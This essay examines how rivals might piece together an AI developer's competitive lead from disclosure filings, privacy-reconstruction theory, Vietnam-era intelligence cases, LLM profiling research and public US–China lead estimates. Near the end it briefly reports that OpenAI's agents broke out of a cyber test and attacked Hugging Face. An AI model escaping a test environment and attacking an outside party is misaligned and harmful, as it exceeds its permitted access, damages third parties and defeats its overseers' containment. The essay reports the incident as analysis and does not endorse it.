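The observer calculates the lead by subtracting the date on which the first developer reached a capability from the date on which the other developer reached it. Suppose the first developer reached a capability between 16 and 31 March, and a rival knows that it reached the same capability on 20 September. The lead was between 173 and 188 days, or about six months. Because the rival knows its own date exactly, its estimate of the lead is as precise as its estimate of the first developer's date.

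An intelligence service that has to estimate both dates must add the two uncertainties. If one developer reached the capability between 16 and 31 March and the other between 1 and 16 September, the lead was between 154 and 184 days. If the service knows only the quarters, the first and the third, the lead could be anywhere from three to nine months.

A rival that had not caught up by 1 August would know only that it was at least 123 days behind. It might also be unsure what it was comparing, because each developer defines its own risk thresholds. If a rival can't tell which of two models, completed two months apart, matches the developer's, it gains little from dating the developer's model to within 16 days.

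The estimate also goes out of date, because it gives the lead at one level of capability and both companies have advanced by the time anyone reads the filings. Suppose the rival needs only four months to make the progress that took the developer six. The lead at the next level has shrunk to four months, but an observer who relies on the March event still believes it is six.

An old estimate of a lead soon becomes unreliable, even if the lead has no steady trend. Suppose the lead typically changes by half a month each month, in either direction, and each change is independent of the others. After four months, the typical change is 0.5 × √4, or one month. The 16-day range for the original date allows an error of only about eight days either side of its midpoint, so by then most of the uncertainty comes from the age of the information.

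Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before developers publish which family an internal model belongs to. The delay would keep competitors from learning immediately that a new model exists, but it does less to hide the size of a lead. If two companies advance at the same pace, an observer can estimate today's lead as accurately from a date six months ago as from one last week. Old estimates also show whether a lead is growing or shrinking. An observer who finds leads of six, five and four months at three successive levels can reasonably expect a lead of about three months at the next.

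### What silence reveals

If a law requires a developer to report something, the absence of a report is also evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has an internal model strong enough to need a new risk tier, and that a developer with such a model would publish a framework change 90 per cent of the time. No change appears. The chance that the model exists is now

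(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 4 per cent.

If a developer with such a model would publish a change half the time, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. So silence is informative only if the developer would probably have had to report. The observer must also allow for the reporting deadline. Under a 30-day rule, silence on 1 June rules out a change before 2 May but not one made in late May.

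Silence reveals much less when no law requires disclosure. Al Ameen tested his program on 128 questions about each of 16 invented firms, leaving out any that did not apply. Of its 512 correct answers, 465 were the most common answer to the question. In 359 of those cases the guess was "no", for instance when the question was whether another company was about to buy the firm. Most firms are not about to be bought, and they do not announce this, so the program was right without having learned anything about the firm. Guessing failed for a payments company that was preparing a funding round, because the program answered that it was not.

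Readers can also learn from a change in a signal. Al Ameen recalls that investors had estimated a retailer's sales from its consecutive order numbers. When the retailer began to skip numbers, investors detected the skipping by counting orders over timed intervals. Similarly, if a developer suddenly began to file shorter summaries, a reader might wonder what had happened that quarter.

Regulators can also reveal information through their actions. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an organisation that watches whom an auditor inspects and uses this to work out who reported it. They set a limit, δ, on how much one report may change the probability of any pattern of inspections. They then prove that one natural safeguard, adding chance to the auditor's selection, can never beat inspecting organisations at random by more than δ, so the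 better this method hides the reports, the less the auditor can use them.

An observer of AI companies could use the same method without seeing any confidential filings. If the European AI Office asked one developer for its technical documentation after a quiet month, a rival that heard about the request might guess that the developer had reported an incident. The guess would be weak, because regulators also carry out routine checks.

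### Anonymised reports about a handful of companies

Suppose there are five large developers, and California's anonymised annual report shows that two of them had incidents involving internal use of a model. An outsider has ten possible pairs to consider. A developer that knows it was one of the two has only four candidates for the other. If a newspaper has already named the other developer, the first developer knows both.

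The total reveals every company's answer if none or all of the five had such an incident. Ganta and colleagues measure anonymity by the number of different values in a group instead of its size, and by that measure five companies with the same answer have no protection.

Changes between reports can also narrow an estimate. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Steinke (2022) gives the example of an employer who sees how many staff are receiving care during pregnancy. The total alone seems harmless, but a rise of one on the day a new employee starts suggests that the new employee is pregnant. Similarly, if the number of AI companies with incidents rose from two to three in the year that New York's public list gained its first new developer, an observer would suspect the newcomer, although one of the companies already listed might have had its first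 incident.

The annual report will probably be among the least useful items for estimating a lead. Its contents may be a year old, and an incident during internal use may have involved a model that was already on sale. The report may mainly help an observer confirm a rumour about a particular developer.

### The reconstruction theorem

Computer scientists have proved how much of a secret database many rough answers can reveal. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) consider a database of *n* people, each with a secret value of 0 or 1. An attacker asks how many people in a given group have the value 1 and gets an answer that is off by at most α*n*, where α is a fraction such as 5 per cent.

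*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that an attacker who asks about every possible group in a dataset of *n* people, which takes 2ⁿ questions, can recover the values of all but 4α*n* of them. With an error of 5 per cent (α = 0.05), the attacker gets at least 80 per cent of the values right.

The attacker picks any set of values that fits all the answers. Suppose this guess is wrong for more than 4α*n* people. Then it must be wrong in the same direction, 0 instead of 1 or the reverse, for more than 2α*n* of them. The attacker asked about every group, including the group made up of exactly those people, and for that group the guessed and true totals differ by more than 2α*n*. But both totals lie within α*n* of the database's answer, so they can differ by at most 2α*n*. This is a contradiction, so the guess is wrong for at most 4α*n* people.

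Asking 2ⁿ questions is infeasible for all but very small databases. In the other result, the attacker needs only a number of random questions roughly proportional to *n*, but the answers must be more accurate, with errors well below √*n* (100 for a database of 10,000 people). The attacker can then recover most of the values with ordinary optimisation software.

Parts of this carry over to AI disclosures. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) notes that fixed published tables can in principle fall under the theorem, because the attacker does not have to choose its questions cleverly. Legislators likewise fix the questions that AI companies must answer, so an observer cannot choose them. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) adds that accuracy depends on how many linearly independent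 statistics the publisher releases, meaning ones that cannot be calculated from the others. By the same rule, three copies of one system card count as one disclosure.

But the theorem does not show that anyone can reconstruct a lead. Even for databases, *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that several different databases may fit the same published figures, just as ten pairs of developers fit the Californian total of two. AI filings are also mostly prose, and a sentence such as "we identified no unacceptable risk" has no usable error bound. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) may offer a closer model, in which a player tries to locate a hidden point from rough distances to it. A notice under a 30-day rule gives such a distance, from a known publication date to a hidden event.

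Even a few filings could reveal a date that a developer wants to keep secret, because a date within a year is one of only 365 possibilities, whereas a database of 10,000 people holds 10,000 secret values. Nine accurate yes-or-no answers could identify the date if each halved the remaining days, since 2⁹ is 512. Real filings reveal less because they are vague and repetitive, and nobody designed them to narrow down a date.

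### The composition rule

Reconstruction attacks led researchers to differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to published figures. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The composition rule gives the total for several releases. If their levels are ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to ε*ₖ*, and the noise in each is independent, then together they are private at the level

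ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*.

Steinke shows that the ε values of independent releases add up because their probabilities multiply, and so the e^ε factors that bound them multiply too. Suppose an attacker thinks two versions of someone's record are equally likely. After one release at ε = 0.1, the attacker can be at most 52.5 per cent sure of either version, and after ten such releases at most 73 per cent. To keep the total at 0.1 over ten releases, the publisher would have to add ten times as much noise to each. A looser form of differential privacy allows a small extra probability δ. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) restates an earlier result that *k* releases at (ε, δ) are together private at (*k*ε, *k*δ), although work since that result has found tighter limits.

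The rule supports the general idea of the mosaic effect, that small losses of secrecy accumulate. But it sets no limit for AI filings, because they contain no random noise. If a filing truthfully places an event in the first quarter, a date in March remains possible but a date in April has zero probability, and no finite ε covers that difference. Steinke points out that organisations whose releases are each differentially private need not coordinate to guard against an attacker who combines them. Like the two hospitals in Alice's case, California, New York and Brussels have no such assurance about the filings they require.

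Both results also assume that the data stay fixed while the attacker collects answers. The current lead changes over time, so filings from March and September may describe different gaps. But the date staff first used a particular model doesn't change, so every later filing that mentions the model gives an observer another chance to estimate that date.

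## Evidence from attempts to infer secrets from scattered records

People have often worked out secrets from harmless-looking records, but in many of the well-known cases a single record revealed most of the answer. A case supports the mosaic idea only if the observer needed several records that each revealed little.

A closer example is a 1951 exercise to which Al Ameen traces the practical case for the mosaic. Using only public sources, researchers reproduced most of a classified order of battle, the list of a country's military units and their locations. They were compiling more than deducing, since a local newspaper might give one regiment's location outright. The secret there was the complete list, whereas an AI lead is a single number, so an observer has to deduce it.

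### Purple Dragon and the flight notices

By the summer of 1966, American bombing in Vietnam was doing less damage than commanders had expected. B-52s were striking targets in South Vietnam, and fighter-bombers were attacking the North. According to *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a partly declassified internal history from the National Security Agency, the agency had found that the North Vietnamese sent alerts before 34 per cent of that year's B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead.

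The agency had also noticed short, formulaic radio messages involving Chinese forces in North Vietnam. Its analysts found that these matched planned American fighter-bomber raids on the north-east of the country almost perfectly. The United States then paused the bombing from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966, and the messages stopped too. At the briefing, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, shouted that "we've been penetrated". The analysts had to combine the messages with the list of raids to discover the link, because neither revealed anything alone, and the pause tested the result almost as an experiment would.

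In December 1966 the Joint Chiefs approved a survey, code-named Purple Dragon, to find out how the enemy was learning about U.S. operations. Seven teams followed each type of operation from planning to completion as an adversary might see it, paying most attention to small details.

One of those details was an unclassified safety filing. International aviation rules required an aircraft crossing from one control zone to another to file a flight plan and reserve its altitude. The control centre then broadcast an unclassified notice to neighbouring centres with the aircraft's path and its entry and exit times. The notices from the centres at Hong Kong, Manila, Taipei and Bangkok also gave the time at which the B-52s would reach Point Juliet, a rendezvous over the sea between Guam and South Vietnam.

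The survey's analysts used the notices to predict where and when the bombs would fall, and were right more than 80 per cent of the time. *Working Against the Tide*, a history written for the NSA by Donzell Betts and colleagues in 1970, reports this result. The analysts drew an arc on a map. Suppose a bomber is due at the rendezvous at noon and flies at 800 kilometres an hour. At 1.30 p.m. it will be somewhere on an arc 1,200 kilometres from the rendezvous. If the notice also states where the bomber will enter Vietnamese airspace, only a short stretch of that arc is possible.

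Routine notices filed with civil authorities revealed air raids to American analysts who were looking for such clues and already knew how the raids worked. The histories do not establish that the North Vietnamese used the notices in the same way, and NSA's account treats them as one of several likely sources of warning. The Air Force also radioed an unencrypted report each time a bomber left Guam, and the military warned villagers in target areas, who might pass the warning on.

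The military closed these leaks by stopping the launch reports, classifying its altitude requests and sending them only to Saigon, and setting up a permanent corridor so it no longer needed a notice for each flight. By April 1967 the enemy was alerting its forces to only 5 per cent of B-52 strikes, with less than half an hour's warning on average. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing the notices.

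The notices are a partial precedent for AI filings. Like those filings, they were routine and existed for safety, and the officials who broadcast them had no reason to think about bombing. But each notice was so precise that an observer needed little else besides the aircraft's speed and a map. The raids were also almost daily, so anyone guessing at targets could see the next morning where the bombs had fallen and correct the method. An AI developer, by contrast, releases a few major models a year and may never confirm when its staff began to use them.

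The survey included a cleaner test on reconnaissance drones. The Air Force sent orders for these flights by coded radio message, and American specialists disagreed about whether the Chinese had broken the code. The analysts looked only at the length of the messages and other outward features, without decoding them, and correctly predicted 18 of the 24 missions they tested. Of the remaining six, three were cancelled and one was planned unusually early. The orders for the other two went by telephone line, so there was no radio message to observe.

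The Air Force then introduced new codes and a secure link. For a time it also sent at least three coded messages every day, including dummies, so that real orders would not stand out. The share of drones it recovered rose from 35 to 70 per cent by November 1967, although *Working Against the Tide* notes that enemy firepower in the areas photographed also affected the figure.

In 1967 an American battalion tested more directly whether the enemy was listening. It had a field unit order several companies by radio to stay out overnight, and secretly told them to come back. The Viet Cong attacked the base that night, apparently expecting to find it weakly defended. The attack could have been a coincidence, and two other Army ruses with false messages drew no response, but there is independent evidence of eavesdropping. Station HYPO recounts that on Christmas Day 1969, American soldiers near Saigon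 captured 12 of the 18 members of a North Vietnamese interception unit, with about 2,000 documents. The released histories contain no similar confirmation for the flight notices.

### Share prices and a bomb design

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian wanted to know what material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. He worked at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, but the colleagues who knew would not tell him. He compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely materials and correctly picked lithium. RAND quickly suppressed his paper. Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in a 2014 article, *The stock market speaks*, and found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose 28 per cent in March 1954, the month of the first big test of the new fuel, and 461 per cent over the year.

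Alchian needed only a short list of candidates and one set of prices. Investors had already done the harder work of combining scattered information, and some of them presumably knew about unusual orders for lithium. How impressive the inference was is hard to judge, because shares in a small company can jump for many reasons, Newhard knew the answer before he started, and the original paper no longer exists to show how clear the signal looked at the time.

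The Nth Country Experiment required combining much more information. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published literature. Three people worked on it in all, and by 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They had some help, since they could describe an experiment in writing and receive the result that the laboratory's own designers expected.

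The physicists' success is weak evidence that observers could infer a company's lead in AI. Physics is the same for everyone, so the physicists could derive what they did not find in the literature, and any design that worked would count. An observer cannot use general knowledge to work out the day a company's staff began to use a model. It can help the observer estimate how long training and testing usually take, but a particular company may be faster or slower.

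### What six readers found about 16 invented firms

The best recent evidence comes from Al Ameen's test on 16 invented firms, each with an 18-month public record. He put 128 questions about the firms' private affairs to six systems and got 1,842 answers that he could score. Two of the systems were versions of his own program, restricted to answers they could base on evidence. The other four were language models that received each firm's whole public record.

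For 56 of the 128 questions, no reader gave a correct answer about any firm. No reader attempted 19 of them, which included total debt, market share, who held majority voting control and how many months of cash were left. These are the exact, current details that a rival most wants and that firms tend not to publish. The count of 56 is an upper limit, because a better reader might find something the six missed. Adding the last reader lowered it from 61.

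Always giving the commonest answer to each question, without opening a document, scored 479 out of 1,842, or 26 per cent. The best language model got 212. The models lost points partly because they often declined to answer, which is what a careful analyst should do when the documents contain nothing relevant. Al Ameen concluded that the usual score mixes three different things, and separated them with an equation:

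accuracy = *L* × *RA* + *G*

*L*, the leakage rate, is the share of all questions whose answers appear in the public record or follow from it. *RA*, the reading accuracy, is the share of those questions that the reader gets right. *G*, the lucky-guess rate, is the share of all questions that the reader gets right without support from the record.

Two firms can get the same score even if one leaks twice as much as the other. Suppose one firm's record supports 20 per cent of the questions, a reader gets 70 per cent of those right, and lucky guesses add 25 percentage points. The score is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.25, or 39 per cent. If another firm's record supports 40 per cent of the questions, its reader gets 60 per cent of those right, and lucky guesses add 15 points, the score is also 39 per cent. The experiment could not measure *L*, the share of questions a record supports, because nobody had labelled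 which of the 1,842 answers the records supported.

The language models also gave quotations as evidence. An auditor checked whether each quotation established the answer, without being shown which answers were right. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with facts that Al Ameen planted in the records.

| Reader | Correct, of 1,842 | Correct, with accurate quotations | Quotation establishes the answer | Planted facts found, of 235 |
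|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 479 | – | – | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 212 | 156 | 42 | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 185 | 98 | 3 | 145 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 148 | 90 | 27 | 120 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 54 | 35 | 137 |

In most cases the models had copied a real sentence that did not prove the answer. One model cited a remark about last year's accounts as evidence that a firm was not preparing a funding round. Anyone who asked a language model to estimate an AI lead from filings could likewise get a plausible number with genuine quotations that do not support it.

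Al Ameen chose 20 questions that no reader had answered correctly and planted the answers in short news articles. The language models then found between 51 and 73 per cent of the planted answers. His own program found 80 per cent, but he had adapted it using the same articles. When another model restated the facts as interviews, podcasts and analysts' notes, the unchanged program found 16 per cent. Later training on other texts raised that to 27 per cent.

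This shows that missing information limited the language models more than reading ability did. Once a document contained the answer, even fairly modest models usually found it. But each planted answer was in one sentence, so the test measures how well a reader finds a revealing fact, not how well they can deduce one from several documents.

A smaller exercise on real companies contains one clear case of combining records. Public logs record the web addresses for which companies obtain security certificates. For Palantir, an American data-analysis company, Al Ameen found 483 numbered addresses that he took to represent deployments of one product. From a sample of certificates, he estimated that the number had grown from 38 in October 2023 to 483 in August 2026, with sudden jumps. One certificate reveals almost nothing, but the dated series gives a growth curve that an observer would like to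 have for an AI developer. He did not check the curve against Palantir's own figures.

His program did much worse with 44 ordinary documents about Apple. It answered ten of the 128 questions, and two answers were plainly wrong, including one that listed Apple as its own main competitor.

The study's main weakness is that its firms are invented. Real companies may leak more, because their employees talk and their suppliers advertise, or less, because they employ people to prevent leaks. Al Ameen, an independent researcher, published the study alone as a preprint. He had read the firms' records many times while building his program, and he gives no uncertainty ranges.

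### Rewording a fact that several records contain

Al Ameen also tested whether a firm could hide a fact by stating it more vaguely. He took the 188 planted facts that his program had found and replaced each with a vaguer but true statement. For instance, in a sentence about who had final approval over major decisions, he replaced the board of directors with "senior governance". The program still found the answer for two facts, so he deleted those sentences instead.

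Afterwards, none of the four language models could find any of the facts it had found before. Deleting every sentence worked equally well but required more editing, and adding harmless true sentences around the facts hid nothing. These results support coarse disclosure less strongly than they appear to. Al Ameen himself calls this an easy case, since each fact was in one place and changing that place was bound to hide it.

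The result was different when he put the same fact in two records. In a companion test on 16 invented people, two separate records listed how many children each person had and which email provider they used. Deleting one record protected nobody, because his program recovered every answer from the other. The program failed only when he deleted both records.

Overlapping disclosure laws are more like the second test. If a developer tells New York only that it used a new model during the third quarter, but its published framework gives the September date when it changed its rules for that model, the vague filing protects very little. An observer can use whichever available document is most precise.

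### Language models that profile people

Research on profiling individuals better shows what happens when software does have to combine clues. It began largely with Robin Staab and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary online posts. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The unusual traffic rule points to Melbourne, and the television series suggests an age of 45 to 50. A person could make the same inferences, but a model can make them for thousands of strangers at little cost.

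In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent, a program in which a language model searches and reasons in several steps. It typically starts with a person's name and employer or university. They sort the facts such an agent can find into those someone states openly, those implied by the context of one source, and "mosaic" facts that appear in no single source.

They illustrate the third kind with a student who posts an acceptance email from a computer security conference, with the name hidden, and says it is their first paper. Another of the student's posts mentions good food near campus, and the site shows the city it was posted from. The city has one university, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent can identify the student by matching the list to the university, though neither post nor the list would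 be enough alone.

Chen and colleagues report that their agent builds profiles with over 90 per cent of the facts correct, in under ten minutes and for less than three dollars. The cost is impressively low, but the result is less informative about mosaics, because a profile also contains facts that an ordinary search would find, such as email addresses, and can be accurate while missing most of what a person wants to hide.

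Facts about people are also easier to guess than facts about firms. In Al Ameen's test on invented people, simply guessing the most common answers was right 53 per cent of the time, about twice the rate for firms. The part of the test that actually combined records used activity logs. Each logged search reveals very little about someone's sleep on its own, but a pattern appears over a month. A simple statistical method used the logs to estimate when each person woke up and went to sleep, and got 21 of 32 answers right.

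Secrets about the student and the sleepers are easier to infer than most secrets about AI developers. The student's name is on the conference list, so the agent only has to eliminate the others. The sleepers repeat their habits every day, so errors average out. Someone estimating an AI developer's lead has no list containing the correct number of months, and each model's lead occurs only once, so errors can't average out.

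### What carries over to AI leads

Labour is largely no longer an obstacle to piecing together scattered records. Purple Dragon needed seven teams, one of them with 39 men, for a survey planned to last four months. In the experiment on invented firms, the most expensive language model read all 16 public records and answered the questions for $2.73. A small company can now afford to read every filing its rivals publish, in any language, and to do so again whenever a new one appears. In *Halperin*, the CIA's mosaic argument depended on an unnamed adversary who would patiently connect small leads, which a language model can now do for a few dollars.

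But if the available filings neither state nor imply when a developer's staff began to use a model, *L* is zero for that question, and even a better reader cannot learn the date from them. An observer may still answer correctly from background knowledge. If most leads in the industry are between three and six months, "about four months" will often be close, and an observer who gives that answer after reading 50 filings may wrongly credit the filings.

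Famous cases are a poor guide to how often reconstruction works, because people remember the successes. If one attempt in ten succeeds, and people report 90 per cent of the successes but only 5 per cent of the failures, two-thirds of the reported attempts will be successes. If other economists at RAND tried to infer secrets from share prices and chose the wrong metal, nobody has had a reason to write about them. Tests with a record of failures as well as successes, such as the 24 drone missions and the 128 questions, are better evidence than Alchian's story.

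Some successful inferences also stay secret. An intelligence service that learned of an AI developer's lead from its filings would keep quiet about it, as the North Vietnamese did about their advance warning of American bombing raids. The United States discovered this because it intercepted their alerts, but a company has no equivalent way to monitor a rival's analysts. It would have to test what could be inferred from its own filings, and no published study appears to have done this with the reports that developers send to authorities in the EU, California, New York and China.

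## What rivals already know without the filings

A disclosure law helps an observer only if the filings contain something the observer does not already know. If a rival can date a developer's model to within a month from public sources, and can do no better after reading and combining every filing, the filings have added nothing. How much they add depends on whether the observer wants to know about the products on sale, the models still inside the company, or the chips, money and staff for its next models.

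### Models on sale

Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Seven days later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published preliminary results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. An outsider can therefore see how a released model compares with others within about a week, without any disclosure law.

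To compare models across many tests, CAISI, the American institute, treats them like students sitting an exam. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimates each model's capability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ), then looks for the date when an American model first matched the capability of a given Chinese model. On its published scale, each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher.

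Converting scores into months is less exact, because scores jump when companies release new models. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.3 on a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's o1-mini set a record of 136.6 on that index on 12 September 2024, and its o1 set one of 142.7 on 17 December. Counting from o1-mini overstates R1's lag at 4.3 months, because R1 is the better model, while counting from o1 understates it at 1.1 months. A straight line between the two OpenAI scores gives a lag of just under three months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends a similar method, fitting smooth trends to both sides' models.

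The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, between 142.8 and 147.0. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range equals about three and a half months of progress. CAISI also tests some American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so a rival that tests the public versions may underestimate what those models can do in areas such as hacking.

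Developers also publish scores in system cards and posts, but each company chooses which tests to report. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests, some of them non-public, put it level with a model eight months old. A system card is good evidence that a model exists and of roughly what it can do, but it doesn't reliably show how many months one developer is ahead of another.

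Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, gives a rival the closest view of a released model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company with that many answers must know in detail what Claude can do. But the answers come only from models on sale, and training on them reduces the lead over the company that Anthropic has and that the answers could help measure. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

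### Unreleased models, chips and money

An outsider can guess when a developer's next model is due from the dates of the last few. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would be due in January 2027. But a person familiar with the company expected it might slip to around mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 2026. Another source said GLM-5.5, an unreleased model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had roughly 3 trillion parameters and had missed its planned November launch. None of the four disclosure regimes would have made those facts public. However, the sources are anonymous, and nobody can count on such leaks when they are needed.

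Some leaks give outsiders access to the models themselves. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Anyone who found the access in time could have tested unreleased models directly and measured their capabilities about as well as those of released models. Those tests would have supplied xAI's half of the comparison needed to measure a lead between two companies' internal models.

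Staff who change jobs give rivals less exact information, but they do so frequently. Toner notes that a valuable training method may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers take such knowledge with them between companies and countries. A new employee can also tell an employer roughly how far their previous employer had got. That estimate may be accurate to within weeks when the person leaves, but it soon becomes outdated.

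Espionage can reveal any version of the lead, but how precisely depends on what the spy can access. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussions and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. The first theft is relevant to the internal lead and the second to the resource lead, though public accounts don't show that anyone used either to estimate a lead.

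A Chinese reader could learn roughly how Anthropic's Mythos model compares with other models from an American government report, although not when Anthropic first had it working. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included scores for Mythos Preview on nine tests. On one that involves building software exploits, it scored 57 per cent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Ten weeks earlier, in April, Lohn had slightly overstated the case in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), telling a congressional commission that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do, because Anthropic was not offering it for others to try.

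Financial statements mainly show a company's resources. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and CAISI put its 2025 revenue at $105 million. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president admitted on a call with analysts that new American restrictions would slow training of the company's models. An observer can learn from such a remark that training will slow, but not by how many months.

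An analyst can use satellite photographs of a site's cooling equipment and substations to estimate its power supply, and from that how much computing power a company could use there. A 100-megawatt site that needs 1.4 kilowatts per chip can run about 71,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days. The photographs don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Photographs of sites in China would also miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts at nearly a quarter of the country's supply. Smuggled chips make up another fifth.

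### Estimates of the American lead over China

Public estimates of the American lead over China in AI, made in 2025 and 2026, range from none to about a year. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Lohn told Congress the lead was "about half a year". In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quoted David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, as putting it at six to nine months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted President Trump as saying only that "we're beating China by a lot".

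After Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its claim on Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in Arena's test of web-page coding. A week later, the British and American institutes found a wide gap in their cyber tests. Both results can be true, because people's preferences between web pages don't measure a model's ability to break into a network.

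The same effect appears in estimates for a single model, DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The tests DeepSeek chose imply a lag of two months, while CAISI estimated eight. Almost all of that six-month difference came from the choice of tests. V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on two high-school mathematics contests, but scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on CAISI's unpublished programming test.

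Later estimates returned to the earlier range. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, gives six to nine months, and the Hindustan Times article gives about six months.

| Date | Source | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average | Best models on a general index |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, in CFR | 3 to 6 months | V4, by its developer's own account |
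| 30 April 2026 | Lohn | About 6 months | Chinese models in general |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | V4 Pro, tests in five fields |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months | Best models |
| June 2026 | Sacks, in Axios | 6 to 9 months | Not specified |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months; about 4 in cyber | GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July 2026 | Axios | None | Kimi K3, people's preferences |
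| 12 November 2026 | Freedom Frequency | 6 to 9 months | Leading laboratories |
| After 19 November 2026 | Hindustan Times | About 6 months | Leading laboratories |

Nearly all estimates that give a figure for the best released models in general fall between six and nine months. Most of the wider spread comes from measuring different things. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because politicians and commentators have probably read Epoch AI and CAISI.

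Some figures for the American lead are differences in model ratings, which do not convert into months. *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a Stanford University report that the top American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gives about 3 per cent, possibly the same number rounded. The Stanford figure is a difference in Arena ratings, which work like chess ratings. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

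Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also trail closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so writers sometimes conflate this gap with China's. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. Both estimates use the same index, but they may differ because the leading models improved faster than that trend during 2026.

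The range may soon change. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projects a gap of up to nine months. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators already serving Chinese customers need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Their applications will presumably give the American government a better count of China's rented computing power than satellites can.

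All of these estimates compare released models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good models in private. Nobody has published a measurement of the gap between the two countries' internal models.

### GPT-6 Astra before its release

A rival that read the news knew a good deal about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, before OpenAI began to release it on 3 September 2026.

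The clearest statement came on 7 August, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical" cyber capability, the top level in the company's safety framework. Much of the rest became public because of an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an independent group that tests AI models, published reports on the attack in late August. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's preparations for the release.

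| Date in 2026 | What became public | Why | What a rival could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Incident | Nothing yet about OpenAI's next model |
| 17 July | Axios named GPT-6 among the systems OpenAI was building | Press report | A successor was on the way, at an unknown stage |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capability, and paused some internal work on Astra | Voluntary | A version good enough to assess already existed |
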